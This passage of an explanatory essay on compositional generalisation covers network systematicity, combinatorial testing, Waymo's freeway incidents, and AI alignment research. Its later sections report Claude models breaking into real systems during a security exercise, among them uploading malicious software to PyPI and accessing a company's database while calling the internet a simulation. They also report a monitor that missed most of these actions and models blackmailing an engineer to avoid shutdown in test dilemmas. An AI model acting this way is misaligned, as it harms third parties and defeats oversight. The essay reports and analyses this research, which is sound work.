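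On that hardest combination, three standard networks and one designed to pick out objects got no pictures right in either task. A fifth network scored 100% when the shape had to shift, which suited its design because the researchers had built it to move only whole rows and columns of the picture. When the shape had to turn, it got some of the easier new combinations right but showed no meaningful generalisation overall.

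The network's last layer also showed which point of the original picture it had copied to each point of the new one. It had moved large parts of the background along with the shape, whereas a network that had learned about objects would have moved only the shape.

The background is all black, so moving it makes no visible difference, and training never penalised the network for doing so. The network's features were right for every picture in the shifting task, so calling them wrong is a little harsh. But the perfect score depended on a restriction that the designers had chosen, so it is little evidence of how the network would do on another task.

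### Whether this explains systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why a mind that can think "dogs chase cats" can also think "cats chase dogs". The codes that McCoy and colleagues found provide part of an answer for networks, because the same vector for "cats" contributes to the code whether cats are chasing or being chased. Smolensky designed his scheme to have this property, whereas the network has it without anyone designing it in.

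DISCOVER falls short of a full explanation because it describes a network's finished vectors, but not how the network computes them or why training produces them. The sorting experiment suggests part of the reason, since networks seem to encode order mainly when their task requires it. But a full explanation would have to rule out a network that can interpret "cats chase dogs" and not "dogs chase cats", and the failures on SCAN and COGS show that training can leave such gaps.

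Fodor and Pylyshyn might reply that the networks that succeed have implemented a symbolic system. McCoy and colleagues disagree, because their formula and edits work well but not perfectly. They think networks approximate symbolic systems without fully implementing them, and that the difference may help networks handle the less regular parts of language. Their imperfect results are weak evidence for this, since a poor choice of roles or an imprecise fit would also make some edits fail. If they are right, systematicity in networks is a matter of degree and depends on training, so some gaps are to be expected.

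## Unfamiliar combinations met by systems in use

If training leaves gaps in what a network can combine, its developers need to find them before anyone relies on it. Testing each part separately won't find them all. For example, a delivery robot that can handle rain, stairs, darkness and dogs one at a time may still fail when it meets a dog on dark, wet stairs.

### A million combinations

Suppose six factors vary on the robot's route, such as the weather, the light and the type of path, and each has ten possible values. Starting from an ordinary day and changing one factor at a time takes 55 tests, one for the ordinary day and nine for each factor. These tests include every value, but the values form 10⁶ = 1,000,000 combinations. Even 10,000 different tests would cover only 1% of them.

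A tester could instead aim to cover every pair of values. Any two factors have 100 possible pairs of values, and each test includes only one of them, so this takes at least 100 tests. The same tests can also cover pairs from the other factors, and 121 well-chosen tests are enough for all six factors. But each test includes only 20 of the 20,000 possible triples, so 100 tests cover at most 10% of them.

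| To cover every… | How many there are | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| single value | 60 | 10 |
| pair of values | 1,500 | 100 |
| triple | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| group of four | 150,000 | 10,000 |
| full combination | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The number of tests a robot needs depends on how the effects of the factors combine. If they add up, like the café prices, 55 tests are enough. If two factors can interact, like the switches over a staircase, the tester needs to test pairs as well. The tester usually doesn't know in advance which case applies. Testing pairs is sensible when only a few tests are possible, since familiar pairs made new triples easier in the robot tests described earlier, but it doesn't guarantee success on triples.

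Random tests can put an upper limit on the overall failure rate, but they easily miss rare failures. A robot that fails on 100 of a million possible combinations has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 random tests. The test results also apply only if the robot meets the same mixture of cases in use. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) notes that the main mathematical theories of learning make a similar assumption, and that no general guarantees exist for out-of-distribution cases. It attributes people's success with few examples largely to strong common-sense expectations about the physical world and human behaviour.

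Testers can use common-sense expectations to skip combinations that don't occur, such as snow in a heatwave, but they may also skip some that do. For example, one image-labelling filter ruled out standing dogs.

### Three kinds of error

A system can go wrong on a new combination in at least three ways. Take a program that books travel for a company's employees.

A system given an unfamiliar request might treat it as a more common one. For example, a booking program might book a flight to London, England, for someone who asked to fly to London, Ontario. Image generators make the same error when they are asked for a horse riding an astronaut and draw the astronaut riding the horse.

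A system might apply a rule when the situation calls for an exception. For example, if a company's rule is to book the cheapest flight, a program might book someone travelling to a funeral on a flight that lands the day after the service.

A system might treat equivalent cases differently. For example, it might approve a hotel room for an employee who writes "my flight was cancelled" but refuse one to an employee who writes "the airline cancelled my flight".

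Inconsistency is the easiest of these errors to test for, because the tester needs only two requests that should get the same answer, and doesn't have to know what that answer is. To find a missed exception, the tester has to recognise that the situation is exceptional. Fixing one error can cause another. If the developers make the program follow every request literally, it will book the flight to Ontario, but it will also book a hotel for 30 nights when someone has typed an extra zero.

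### Driverless cars and closed lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that a Waymo car also tried to pass highway patrol cars setting up a blockade that month. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company to keep its cars off the state's freeways.

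Waymo reports in its own published analyses that, overall, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

These facts are consistent. Waymo told ABC News that the freeway incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they wouldn't count as injury crashes. A rare weakness can also have little effect on an average. If a fleet met a closure once every 100,000 miles and always drove into it, it would enter 1,000 closures in 100 million miles and still drive normally nearly all the time. The crash record is useful for judging the cars' overall safety, but it is a poor guide to how they handle one unusual situation.

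A freeway closure could be an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts. The cars had presumably encountered cones, workers and fast traffic many times, but perhaps not in that arrangement. This explanation is an inference. The sensors might instead have missed the cones, the map might have shown the lane as open, or the workers might have marked the closure badly. Three separate sensor faults on the same stretch of road would be a surprising coincidence, but cars with the same software and maps could easily make the same mistake.

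The patrol car incident looks more like a missed exception. Passing slower vehicles is usually fine, but not when they are police cars holding back traffic. Again, the car may simply not have recognised them as police cars.

Waymo had paused freeway trips in several cities in May to improve how its cars respond to construction zones. According to the state, the November incursion happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections. The corrections may have worked only for closures like the earlier ones. Before its cars can return to the freeways, Waymo has to provide evidence that they can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. This is demanding because construction zones vary in many ways at once.

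### Models that called the internet a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. Each began as a security exercise in which the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

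The model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python packages. Fifteen outside computers installed it. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model's written reasoning generally described the internet as a simulation.

The researchers later showed each result the model had received during the incident, by itself, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model didn't mention the issue for 27% of its actions. But for the other 72%, it described the results as part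 of the simulation. The model judged the results better one at a time than in combination, like the models that knew which tools were electrical but miscounted them.

The instructions gave the model good reason to expect a simulation at first. Suppose it had started out 99% sure that it was in one, and each result was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The incident lasted nearly 1,900 actions, but seven independent results would have been enough to make the real internet the more likely explanation, since 2⁷ = 128 exceeds the starting odds of 99 to 1.

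This calculation no longer works if the model assumes the simulation is good enough to produce exactly the same results. In another incident, an internal research model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. A person would probably reject that idea, because nobody would go to so much trouble for an exercise.

Both models may have treated an unusual case as the usual one. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one when uncertain. But a mistaken belief can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Researchers replayed the moment before it committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. In 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, its output stated that the target might be real, yet it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, the same as before.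 Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the software in 22% of replays.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. After failing to find the hidden information in its practice target, it came across a real company with nearly the same name. In its reasoning, the model described the company's website as real but assumed that anything it could reach was part of the exercise. It applied a rule without a necessary exception. Researchers replayed the incident to test what would make the model stop, and the table shows how often it still accessed the company's system.

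| Information added | Still accessed the system (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 69 |
| a record showing that the company had existed for years | 67 |
| a notice on the system forbidding access | 23 |
| a firm instruction from the operator | 0 |

Mythos 5 also responded inconsistently to the same instruction. A reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity makes it more likely to continue.

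Anthropic says it had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and also had no solution within the permitted systems. This untested combination may have caused the failures, but that is an inference. Rival explanations are momentum, training in simulated environments, and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by means the designers didn't intend. Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause.

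One experiment does suggest that the lack of a solution mattered. The internal research model lost access to its practice target partway through. When researchers replayed that moment with new instructions allowing it to end an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns.

Anthropic has since built tests that combine these conditions. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. No safe test can cover the most important case, in which the victims are real.

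Monitoring a model while it works may not solve the problem either. One monitoring program flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning described them as harmless parts of a simulation. When researchers removed that reasoning, the program flagged about 50%.

### Whether values carry over to new situations

Since developers can't test every situation, they also try to give models values to guide them in situations nobody anticipated. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this at Anthropic. The main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma, such as one where it could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved after different kinds of extra training.

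| Extra training | Text used (million tokens) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 22 |
| similar dilemmas, with the model behaving well | 30 | 15 |
| similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3 |
| the same, with more examples | 85 | about 1 |
| advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

In the last row, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training differs much more from the test. This training also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader set of tests. Training on similar dilemmas lowered misbehaviour on the original test but not on the broader ones, so a developer who looked only at the original test would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

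The unfamiliar setting doesn't explain the success by itself, because the quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. A model produced the advice by writing a first answer and then rewriting it to match Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%.

Other training materials also generalised. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Making ordinary safety training more varied helped slightly, even when some of the variety came from descriptions of tools the model didn't need.

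This might be a form of compositional generalisation, in which the model combines a familiar value with an unfamiliar situation. But the experiments changed the setting, the topic and the style of the answers together, so they can't isolate that ability. The model might instead have become more cautious in general, or learned more about the kind of character it should play. Some evidence supports the character explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude, which is also an example of treating equivalent cases differently.

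It is unclear how well these improvements last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements survived further reinforcement learning, but this training also aimed to make the models less harmful, so it would be expected to help. In a separate project on automating alignment research, Anthropic acknowledged it hadn't tested whether improvements survive extensive training on other tasks.

The improvements also have clear limits in practice. Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 still attacked a real company. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented further cases of models from several developers misbehaving, including by sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

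Mythos 5 allows a more direct comparison. Anthropic had developed training in which some tasks were impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting that they were. Anthropic left this training out of the final Mythos 5, partly because it seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. Researchers later gave a partly trained version of the model a wider range of alignment training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence that the training helps, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations, because some of the training closely resembles the tests, which include tasks that a model can't complete within the rules.

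Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs to study what happens inside its models, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. This suggests that the company can't yet reliably predict from behavioural tests how well its training will carry over.

Lindsey also warns that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The investigators of the security incidents relied mainly on written reasoning, so similar failures may become harder to explain.

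### What common-sense scores predict

Companies and researchers often use standard tests of common sense to compare models. A typical question might be "The sofa wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide. What was too wide?" If such tests measure a general ability, models that do well on them should also do well on other tasks that need common sense.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, checked this with 23 open models from six families. They used four well-known tests, revised versions of those tests, and eight other tasks. The tasks included working out what someone wrongly believes, understanding indirect requests, recognising sarcasm and following physical events in a story.

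The standard tests were a poor guide to which model would be best at another task. On average, a model's rank changed by six places between a common-sense test and one of the other tasks. Usually, at most one of the top three models on the common-sense test was also in the top three on the other task.

The researchers also tried to predict each family's results from those of the other five. They first used the models' sizes and scores on three tests of grammar, mathematics and science, then added the common-sense scores. The table shows how accurate the predictions were, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

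| Task | Without common-sense scores | With common-sense scores |
|---|---|---|
| false beliefs | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| physical events | 0.04 | 0.45 |

These were the two clearest successes. The common-sense scores helped somewhat to predict whether models recognise what a sentence takes for granted, but predictions for sarcasm and for one test of social situations remained worse than guessing the average. The subject of a test didn't reliably matter. For example, tests of social common sense did not consistently predict social tasks better than tests of physical common sense did.

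Part of the problem may be measurement error. The test of social situations had only 31 questions, so a model that would get half of all such questions right could easily score from 40% to 60% by chance. The study also scored models by the probabilities they gave to different answers, which can understate a model's ability. And it covered only open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading systems of late 2026.

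Improving the standard tests didn't make them better predictors. One revised test, WinoWhat, rewords the questions in an older test, WinoGrande. The correlation between models' scores and their results on false beliefs was 0.88 for WinoGrande but only 0.35 for WinoWhat. If both tests measured the same knowledge, rewording the questions should have made little difference.
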